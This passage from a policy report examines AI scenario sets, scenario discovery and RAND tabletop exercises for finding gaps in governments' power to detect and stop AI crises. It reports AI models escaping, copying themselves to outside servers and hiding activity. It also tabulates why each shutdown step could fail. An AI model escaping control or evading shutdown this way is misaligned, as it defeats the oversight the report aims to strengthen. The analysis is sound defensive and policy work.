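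Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If an agency fails in Take-Off, an analyst can't easily tell whether the cause is the pace of progress, the hidden goals or the race with China. The 2023 set offered a better comparison because, according to the annex on changes since then, it included two scenarios with highly capable AI, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4. GO-Science merged the two because they overlapped, and gave the combined scenario a safety score of 1, which it thought reflected the theme more accurately.

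An analyst can restore the comparison by changing one score at a time. Suppose the test concerns Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the government. In Take-Off, the United States gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to the leading systems several months after its own officials get them. If the analyst raises the security score to 4 and changes nothing else, the institute still sees each model months late, because making the AI more trustworthy does not give the institute earlier access.

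The annex also lists a rise in adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario of mass job losses, because many firms would have to use AI before it could displace so many workers. Capability falls from 3 to 1 in what is now Open Frontier, so that the scenario represents a slowdown. Augmented Growth is new. GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures in 2023, and it added this one to balance risks with opportunities. The scores are less exact than they appear, since the annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access while the scenario itself has a 3.

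### Leaving out British policy and the odds

None of the five scenarios includes new British government policies. GO-Science leaves them out so that departments can add their own and see what difference they make. If a scenario already included a successful new regulator, officials could not use it to find out whether they needed one.

By 2030 in the Take-Off scenario, unemployment is above recession levels, there are mass protests, and a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Real ministers would have reacted to some of this earlier, and GO-Science acknowledged in its first report that a government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible. An analyst who tests today's institutions, unchanged, against the world of 2030 will therefore exaggerate their failure. It is better to start the test at the beginning of the scenario and work out, year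 by year, what the institutions would have learned and done.

Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, allied safety standards cover the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, and it is hard to see how Britain could have adopted them without a policy. Using this scenario to test a proposed international safety body would mean assuming much of what the test was meant to establish.

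GO-Science also gives no likelihoods, which it put outside the project's scope. It argues that under deep uncertainty, neither more data nor calculation can determine which future will happen. Working in four of the five scenarios therefore does not mean that a policy has an 80 per cent chance of working. The five are not a random sample, and if GO-Science had kept its two scenarios of highly capable AI separate, the same policy might have worked in four of six.

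Departments can choose their own scenarios from the set. The Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible. This made the scenarios more useful for health policy, but the selection left out Open Frontier, in which frequent cyber attacks disrupt critical infrastructure. Those attacks might be a demanding test for a hospital even without more capable AI.

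### Speed and concentration

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, appears simpler. It sorts the future by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control it. The five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Diplomacy, for example, ends in either Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause.

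To build its scenarios, CFG says it started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It treated each as either true or false. Automated AI research, for instance, counted as achieved if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast. Nine factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG's staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

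CFG worked mainly with pairs and triplets of factors, which is efficient but means that each judgement can remove many scenarios. Ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128 of the 512. CFG ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it judged that AI would not become a high enough security priority without that automation. But governments can race because they expect automation, before anyone has achieved it. The United States created its Super Intelligence Force to protect its lead when METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, short of CFG's threefold threshold. The force is far smaller than the projects CFG had in mind, but it suggests that rivalry can begin before AI research is automated.

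Reviewers corrected some of the team's other assumptions. The first draft had the arms race leading to acute conflict, but experts suggested that rival states might settle into a long, wary stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings, Hot War and Multipolar World. The difference matters for testing institutions, which would have years to negotiate and inspect during a stand-off but perhaps only days in a war.

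CFG divides its scenarios into dated stages, so readers can compare them with events earlier than they could check a description of 2030 alone. In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of data and investment has stalled progress by late 2026. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic rules out this timetable, but not a later slowdown like the one in Slow Burn.

### One story in detail

*AI 2027* follows one imaginary company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. It was written one period at a time, each time by asking what would probably happen next, until it reached an ending. It draws on trends, expert comments and tabletop exercises. A second, more hopeful ending was added later.

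The sequence of events is the most useful part of the story for testing institutions, because it prompts questions that tables of scores don't. In the story's autumn of 2027, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its developers. The White House sets up an oversight committee with the company, and the story splits into two branches, one in which the committee slows down and one in which it carries on. An analyst can ask when officials should have found out without the leak, what legal authority the committee has, and whether it could enforce a decision that the company opposed.

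A reformer who relied on *AI 2027* alone might conclude that protecting whistleblowers matters most, because in that scenario a leak brings the government in. That may be right, but the reformer would also need to consider how the government would do if nobody leaked the memo, or if three companies reached the same point together. A storyline is most useful for examining one path closely after a broader set of scenarios has shown that the path deserves it.

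### Searching for failure

An analyst can start with a policy and look for futures in which it fails, instead of writing the futures first and then testing the policy in them. Groves and Lempert did this for California water management in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). Their approach became known as scenario discovery. It is part of robust decision making, the RAND method that Lempert and others had described in 2003.

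The analyst runs a computer model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and records whether the policy meets its goals in each run. An algorithm then searches for a simple set of conditions that most of the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines such a scenario as a set of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals. In a presentation on the method, Lempert (2016) describes a Colorado River study that tested strategies on 24,000 possible paths and tracked 26 measures of performance, from water supply to recreation.

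An invented example shows how this could work for an AI regulator. Suppose AI is advancing at *s* times its old pace, and an agency needs *d* days to learn of an incident and issue an order. During that time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in *s* × *d* days. Suppose also that the order comes too late if *s* × *d* exceeds 90. If *s* takes each whole number from 1 to 12, and *d* runs from 5 to 60 in steps of five, there are 144 possible futures, and the agency fails in 98 of them.

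A planner could summarise these failures with the rule "at least four times the old pace and a delay of at least 20 days". The rule includes 81 futures, and the agency fails in 80 of them. Analysts judge such a rule by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that the rule includes, here 80 of 98, or 82 per cent. Density is the share of the included futures that are failures, here 80 of 81, or 99 per cent.

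These scores are excellent, but the rule misses 18 failures. In half of them, AI advances at only two or three times the old pace, and the agency fails because it takes 35 days or more to act. Those futures are the closest to what METR found at Anthropic, so a planner who remembered only the rule would overlook the most immediate danger. Coverage and density at least make the omission visible, which an expert vote would not.

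Scenario discovery needs a model of the system being tested. The Colorado River study could use the planners' existing simulation of the river, but no comparable model exists of how governments respond to AI, and the 90-day limit above is an assumption. The analyst also chooses the range of each input, so the 98 failures out of 144 don't amount to a 68 per cent chance of failure. The method is useful here mainly because it works backwards from a failure to the conditions that would cause it. A planner can do this without a computer by asking what would have to happen for a particular agency to fail and writing a scenario around the answer.

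### Who chooses, and what they leave out

Selection bias arises when the way people choose scenarios favours certain kinds of danger. A well-known case is the US government's *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), a set of 15 catastrophes for federal, state and local authorities to prepare for. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including four chemical attacks, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

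The set of scenarios affected what governments could do. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* describes it as one of six documents that would guide federal funding and efforts to build emergency response capabilities. But planning lagged, and in *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*, Mayer and Carafano (2007) complained that the federal government still had no comprehensive system for large-scale disasters and urged it to give the scenarios higher priority.

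Having 12 terrorist attacks among the 15 scenarios, three or four years after September 2001, suggests a distortion but doesn't prove one. The planners wanted a small set that covered the range of responses the country might need, and a radiological bomb and an outbreak of plague require different ones. A more telling weakness is that none of the 15 was an accident; even the chlorine tank explosion was an attack. Such a set prepares investigators to look for a culprit, but prepares them less well for a disaster that nobody intended. The Justice Department's AI task force has a similar gap because it deals with misuse.

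The omissions in AI scenario sets are less obvious. CFG says it dropped the combination in which powerful downloadable models spread without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. That choice is reasonable for finding weaknesses in defences against misuse. But the set is not evidence that open models lead to misuse, and it would be a mistake to use it to judge a proposed ban on them, because it leaves out a future in which the ban would do the most harm.

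The same people also advise several projects. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, were among CFG's experts, and two other specialists contributed to both CFG's scenarios and the British set of 2026. CFG excluded people directly affiliated with the industry, while GO-Science's outside experts included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. There are good reasons for either policy, and few people know the subject. But when several sets include a runaway take-off and a race with China, the shared advisers make that agreement weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups.

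Planners can partly remedy this by publishing the combinations they discarded and their reasons, as CFG did for some of its own, and by letting outsiders restore one. They can also choose scenarios at regular intervals along a few scales, as some do with three scales for AI crises, so that no one person's main concern dominates the set, although someone still has to choose the scales.

### Vivid stories and sticky numbers

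Even a balanced set of scenarios can mislead its readers, because people tend to think that what they can easily imagine is likely, as already seen with detailed scenarios. Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the "simulation heuristic" in 1982. In an earlier experiment, before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

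Disaster scenarios may have an advantage over less dramatic ones. In a small study that GO-Science commissioned on how the public saw its first scenarios, participants found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the opportunities. Officials may likewise give more attention to a gripping account of a rogue system than to a slow loss of expertise in their own department, even though that loss could disable the department just as thoroughly.

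Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one encounters. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

Numbers in AI scenarios have far better support than that, which makes them harder to set aside. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and readers will keep seeing it even though Kokotajlo has since moved his own forecast later. One project's figures can also influence another's. CFG generally used *AI 2027*'s projections as the upper limit for the computing power behind the largest model each year. Its initial growth rates range from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 in Take-off, compared with the 3.4 that *AI 2027* projected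 for the leading company. CFG also consulted other research, and the figures may be sound, but a planner would be mistaken to treat similar numbers in the two projects as independent confirmation.

The best-supported remedy is to have people explain an alternative outcome. The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who had explained one outcome became less biased towards it after explaining a different, plausible one. A scenario with two endings encourages this, especially if readers have to defend both. Such experiments mostly involved students and everyday questions, so the effect on officials considering AI may be smaller.

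Plainer names should also help. GO-Science has replaced "AI Wild West" with "Open Frontier" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" with "Take-Off", while CFG still has a scenario called "Decentralised mayhem". In a test of institutions, it would also be sensible to have officials write down, before they read any scenario, how long their agency takes to obtain information, get legal advice and issue an order. If they estimate those times afterwards, they may unconsciously fit them to the pace of the story.

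## How institutional gaps are derived from scenarios

Analysts turn a scenario into a list of missing functions by asking, at each event, who would have to act and whether they could.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a useful first case, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers could stop the model. Almost all of these questions are hard to answer for the United States.

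### An escaped model, step by step

The developer has the best chance of noticing the escape, since the copying starts on its own machines. If the developer misses it, the cloud provider may see only a new customer with a valid payment method. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

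Private companies did both jobs. If an AI escaped, a government would probably hear about it from one of them and would then have to judge how serious the escape was. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

It is also unclear which agency would take charge, and an official with urgent news would have several offices to call. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates, and the Justice Department's task force deals with misuse by people. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, to lead on AI risks across the federal government, with enough money to do the job. According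 to Lau and colleagues, members of the House formed a caucus in November 2026 to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus can only investigate and advise.

The legal position is worse. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. Only one of the binding provisions, in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, applies specifically to general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market, but this does little about a model that was never on the market. The United States has no federal law for stopping AI systems.

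Officials can sometimes use an older power for a new purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. An improvised order can therefore work quickly, but this one worked because Anthropic still controlled the models. An order against an escaped copy would have to go to whoever owns the computers running it, and it is far from clear that export law covers such an order.

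A cloud provider can usually close an account under its own terms without an order, so the lack of a legal power to order the closure matters mainly if the provider refuses or cannot be reached. Such a power would not help if the provider doesn't know which account to close.

The bills now under discussion would not close this gap. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could justify an emergency order, including a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. That describes the escape well, but the bill excludes models kept for internal use and those that earn less than $500 million a year.

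A British proposal has the same flaw. MPs have backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment, published in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), defines AI that is "used or deployed" as AI made available to a substantial number of people in the country or to essential services, so an unreleased model appears to fall outside the definition. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

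Finally, the analyst adds up the time it takes to detect the escape, work out what happened, decide on a response and carry it out. All of this has to happen before the model spreads too far to be stopped. If working out what happened takes four days, as it did in July, and complying with an order takes 90 minutes, a faster order saves almost no time. The Kill Switch Act similarly addresses delay after an order but not the 15-day reporting period before it. A company could ask for a review within 48 hours of an order but would have to obey in the meantime, according to CNews' *В США обяжут разработчиков устанавливать на ИИ-модели «стоп-кран»* (2026).

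### Five kinds of gap

It helps to separate these failures because they need different repairs. In a knowledge gap, nobody who could act knows what is happening or understands what it means. In an authority gap, somebody knows and has the tools but lacks the legal power. In a means gap, somebody has the legal power but lacks the staff or technology to use it. In a coordination gap, several bodies each hold part of the response, but none is responsible for joining the parts. In a time gap, everything needed is in place but works too slowly.

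An analyst can distinguish the institutional gaps in a scenario by filling one at a time and rerunning the scenario. For example, the Department of Homeland Security might fail to stop an AI model because it doesn't know which cloud account the model is using and has no legal authority to close it. If Congress let the department close any cloud account in the country, the response would still fail, because the law would supply the missing authority but the department still wouldn't know which account to close.

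*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI system that has escaped control, and why each might fail. The last column is an attempt to sort these failures by kind, which the paper does not do.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the activity | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides it, or nobody is watching closely | Knowledge |
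| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about | Knowledge |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control | Means |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Authority, time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network and data centre companies | Many companies must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Coordination, authority |
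| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad | Means, authority |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Even a lawful order might not work, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent cases kept running on backup power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could use smaller and less visible sites than the one where it was trained. Their analysis applies to systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, which may exclude a model that has already copied itself once.

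Some of the missing means are technical. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends ways to find the hardware that a rogue system runs on, and strict identity checks at cloud providers and other services it might use. According to the paper, a system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward to shut down, but one that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop.

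Perez provides some evidence on how often a lack of authority is the problem, from 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models coded the incidents independently, and Perez settled some of their disagreements. Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

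Among systems that act with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five, the reverse of the overall pattern. This suggests that an escaped model may not mainly call for new law, but the evidence is thin because 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The overall figure also depends on a coding convention that counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges that another reader might classify many of those cases as technical.

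### An earlier assessment of the US government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses scenarios to look for gaps in the federal government's response to AI emergencies. For each scenario, the paper names a threat, describes a plausible way it could unfold, lists how the government could detect, prevent or respond to it, and then looks for what is missing. The three scenarios are a company automating its AI research and losing control of the result, a foreign state stealing a powerful model, and people using a freely downloadable model to develop biological weapons.

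In the first scenario, information can reach the government without reaching anyone who will act on it, which is why escalation comes between detection and response. Some employees at the company are worried, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. If one of them reaches a government office, a junior official may not know where to send the report, and a senior official may not see why an AI that is good at AI research threatens national security.

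Wasil and colleagues also found a gap in the reporting rules of the time. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed a dangerous capability during development, outside a formal test, would not have had to tell anyone. The researchers made ten recommendations, including regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline staffed by people who understand the threats, auditors stationed inside the companies, and an office for AI emergencies.

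President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the details of the assessment are out of date. But Perez's survey indicates that in 2026 the government still lacked the power to respond as Wasil and colleagues wanted, by halting development and securing the model within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs.

In the other two scenarios, little could be done once the model had spread. Wasil and colleagues concluded that preparation for these scenarios should focus on prevention, by protecting models from theft and controlling the release of dangerous ones. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises a framework in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists prevention as a separate element alongside anticipation, preparation and response.

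Three well-developed scenarios are enough to reveal gaps, but they are a poor basis for deciding which gaps to prioritize. A government that can carry out only two of the ten recommendations needs to know which ones would help in most scenarios, including those that Wasil and colleagues did not write.

### From stories to a matrix

Mengesha and colleagues try to make that choice systematic by adapting capability-based planning, in which defence and emergency planners decide what they must be able to do across many situations instead of preparing for the most likely one. "Capability" here refers to what a government can do, not an AI model.

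The paper begins with a library of scenarios in four classes of threat, which are loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber attacks. It divides each class by three two-way questions, which give eight combinations per class. For loss of control, the questions are whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. For cyber attacks, they are whether somebody intended the outcome, whether few or many actors have the AI and whether it acted without human approval. The paper gives the library's total as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

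They then define each capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment or containing its computing power. This forces planners to specify what the government would do and to what, so "respond to a rogue AI" does not count as a capability. The full list has 65 capabilities.

Raters assess each capability in each scenario. Three of the judgements are yes or no:

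- *A*, applicable, means that the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- *D*, deployable, means that a generally competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
- *N*, necessary, means that it has no realistic substitute, so that the response fails without it or without other measures that depend on it.

Raters also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness, *E*, runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities, *X*, measures the harm the action itself does. A score of 1 means the action takes only money and effort, and 3 means the harm lasts for years or falls on people the crisis hardly threatened. Each scenario has a severity, *S*, of 1 for a national or systemic crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

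The ratings depend heavily on when the government acts. Closing one cloud account might stop an escaped model with almost no harm in the first hour, but a week later the same action might mean cutting off thousands of innocent customers. Mengesha and colleagues therefore break each scenario into points in time. They rate effectiveness and harm at the first point when the need exists, a well-intentioned government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target. To judge whether the government could improvise the capability, they move forward to the last point before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful.

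A decision rule then turns the ratings into priorities. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's condition.

| Rule | Condition | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | *A* and *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2 | Capabilities that help without severe harm |
| Decisive-only | *E* = 3 and *X* ≤ 2 | Capabilities that change the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | *E* ≥ 2 and *X* = 1 | Capabilities that help and cost only money and effort |
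| Load-bearing | *N* and *E* ≥ 2 | Capabilities with no substitute |
| Worst-case | *N* and *E* ≥ 2 and *S* = 3 | Capabilities with no substitute in existential crises |

The paper also gives a looser version of the last rule, which requires only *S* ≥ 2 and so includes global catastrophes. The difference could matter to a government that cares about disasters well short of extinction.

### A toy example

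The following matrix is invented. It compares a power to shut off computing with a body that coordinates the response. Both apply in all four scenarios.

| Scenario | Coordination | Compute shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped model on rented computers | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 3, *X* = 2 |
| Attack with an AI-designed pathogen | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 1, *X* = 2 |
| Cyber attack from many home computers | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 1, *X* = 2 |
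| Officials use AI to seize power | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 1, *X* = 2 |

Under the no-regret rule, coordination ranks first because it qualifies in all four scenarios and the shut-off in only one. Under the decisive-only rule, the shut-off wins 1 to 0, because coordination never changes the outcome by itself. Both rules use the same ratings, but the results differ because each rule assumes a different goal for the government's preparations.

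Making the escaped-model scenario more probable would not reverse the no-regret result, because coordination also qualifies in that scenario. The rule gives the same credit to a measure that helps partially as to one that is decisive. A government that followed only this rule might build an excellent coordinating body but have no measures for it to order.

The choice of scenarios affects the result even though the scenarios are unweighted. Suppose a third capability, a public warning service, meets the no-regret condition only in the pathogen and cyber scenarios. It scores 50 per cent, ahead of the shut-off at 25 per cent. Replacing the single escape scenario with four versions, each in a different country, increases the library to seven scenarios. The shut-off then qualifies in four of them, or 57 per cent, and overtakes the warning service, which falls to 29 per cent, although there is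 no new evidence about the danger.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Leaving scenarios unweighted avoids having to estimate their probabilities, but the mix of scenarios in the library then determines how much each class of threat counts. Their method gives each class roughly a quarter of the total. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they also choose the most severe one, which probably makes drastic measures seem more necessary.

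### The pilot and its limits

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The research team rated them itself, at most twice each, and considers the resulting rankings tentative. The results are best read as a demonstration of what a larger study might find.

The team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need advance preparation. It also calculated a "pre-positioning gap" from how often scenarios called for a capability and how often a government could improvise it. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyber attacks. This makes sense because governments already have public health agencies and computer emergency teams that could do some of the work even if AI were involved, whereas no comparable body exists for an AI system that nobody controls.

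Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that acquired 11 of the 12 might still fail completely. But the decision rules score each capability separately, which could lead a government to acquire only the highest-ranked few. The definition of necessity may inflate the count, because it includes any capability that other essential measures depend on.

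Most rules gave a similar ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to act before settling its attitude to risk. But some of this agreement follows from how the rules are defined. Anything that passes the do-no-harm rule must also pass the no-regret rule, and anything that passes the worst-case rule must also pass the load-bearing rule. The decisive-only rule gave a different ranking. Mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing an AI's deployment came first at 0.32, or about nine in 28.

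A rating convention may also favour coordination. Raters assume that the steps a capability depends on are missing and that the steps that follow it are in place. This lets them judge each capability separately, but it means they rate a coordinating body as if the agencies it calls on could do their jobs, and a power to shut off a model as if nobody had told the government where the model was.

The timing convention assumes a well-intentioned government, so it leaves out an important objection to emergency powers. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street Institute doubts that the government could use a shut-off power quickly enough and thinks officials are far more likely to use it wrongly. A rater can record the harm that a proper shutdown would do under *X*, but has no obvious place to record the risk of an improper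 one. This omission is serious because the method treats concentration of power as one of its four main threats.

### Comparing what is needed with what exists

The matrix shows which capabilities a crisis would require, but not which of them a particular government lacks. Mengesha and colleagues assume a generally competent state and leave auditing real governments to later work. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, but no department is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

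Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, starts instead with the documents of real institutions, 133 public policies and rules from five universities in Western Australia. He finalised the collection before testing it, then wrote 15 scenarios in five families. In each family, the activity stays recognisable while the AI takes on more of it, first assisting a person, then doing a task on the person's behalf, and finally acting with standing authority. For example, an AI helps a student draft an assignment, then produces the assignment, and then completes a whole semester's work.

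For each university and scenario, Poudyal checked six links in a chain. The documents had to cover the situation, give somebody the authority to decide, avoid contradicting each other, provide a procedure people could follow, protect the rights at stake and allow for revision. He did not average the scores, because clear principles do not help a student if nobody has the power to decide the case. The breakpoint is the first level at which an essential link fails.

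The documents resolved six of the 75 cases outright. They resolved another 14 through structured discretion, in which a named decision-maker applies stated criteria and the person affected can seek a review. The other 55 were indeterminate. The universities had a workable way to resolve 16 of the 25 cases where AI assisted a person, four of the 25 where it acted on a person's behalf and none of the 25 where it acted with standing authority.

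In 50 cases the documents named somebody responsible but did not say clearly enough how that person should decide. This result depends on Poudyal's strict standard. Thirty of the 50 cases had no other essential failure, so a reader who trusts a dean to improvise would find far fewer breakdowns. Poudyal also coded everything alone, and public documents cannot show what staff would do. Even so, the method can distinguish an institution with nobody in charge from one that has appointed somebody without giving them a usable power.

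The same approach would suit AI regulators. An analyst could hold the developer and the danger constant while moving the model from public sale to internal use, and then to computers the developer does not control. At the first level, the Kill Switch Act would provide a named authority, criteria for acting, a procedure and a route for review. Its breakpoint is the second level, because the bill does not cover internal use. Extending it to internal use would move the breakpoint to the third level, where Homeland Security could issue a valid order to a company that no longer had the means to obey it.

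## Crisis exercises with people in the decision-makers' roles

Tabletop exercises are facilitated discussions in which participants play decision-makers responding to an unfolding scenario. Researchers use them to study whether the officials in charge would agree to order a shutdown, and how long they would argue first. Comparing a scenario with the law can show only whether Homeland Security has the power to order one.

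### What role-play adds to desk analysis

An exercise can bring out disagreements within a government, which an analyst working alone tends to treat as a single actor. The person playing the Treasury secretary may oppose a shutdown that would close the banks, while the person playing the energy secretary wants it immediately to protect the grid. The group must make a recommendation before the session ends, so its members have to act on incomplete information. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Players may also propose things that the exercise's designers never considered.

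Some experimental evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a comparison based on six conflicts. People who read a description and used their own judgement predicted the parties' decisions correctly 28 per cent of the time, and experts in game theory did so 37 per cent of the time. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. But those role-plays mostly involved opposing parties who dealt with each other directly. In the best-known exercises on AI, all the participants sit on the same side and learn from a briefing what China or an AI company has done, so these exercises may not improve predictions as much.

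### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND first used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation. Its report *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND adapted the method in 1995 for an imaginary cyber conflict during a regional military crisis. Participants included senior national security officials and representatives of the telecommunications and computer industries. RAND ran the exercise six times and revised it along the way.

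The current "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and need no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which the heads of the main departments meet to advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the participants on a crisis. They then discuss what it means, consider options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course of action. The crisis usually gets worse in a second turn, and the participants reconsider their first decisions. In some sessions, they also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

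In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. The exercises therefore give participants a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world much like today's apart from the changes the scenario specifies, as in nearcasting. The crisis is also a sign of progress towards transformative AI, so participants have to handle an emergency while working out what it shows about the technology.

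Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. These took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people per session. He announced a series of reports on scenarios including Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. The programme has since grown, and RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations.

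### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyber attack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

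The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the country would need to work even more closely with China to lock down networks before the agents could spread. Being unable to attribute the attack quickly is dangerous because the government could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could destroy the cooperation needed in the second.

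Participants looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous machines. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but doubted that the government had the means to do so on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too general to identify specific systems to shut down. Many of the robots might also have been made abroad, in which case the government would need help from foreign manufacturers.

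Some runs raised important points that others missed. All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks they would use. Two groups discussed how the public would react, but neither settled the question. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

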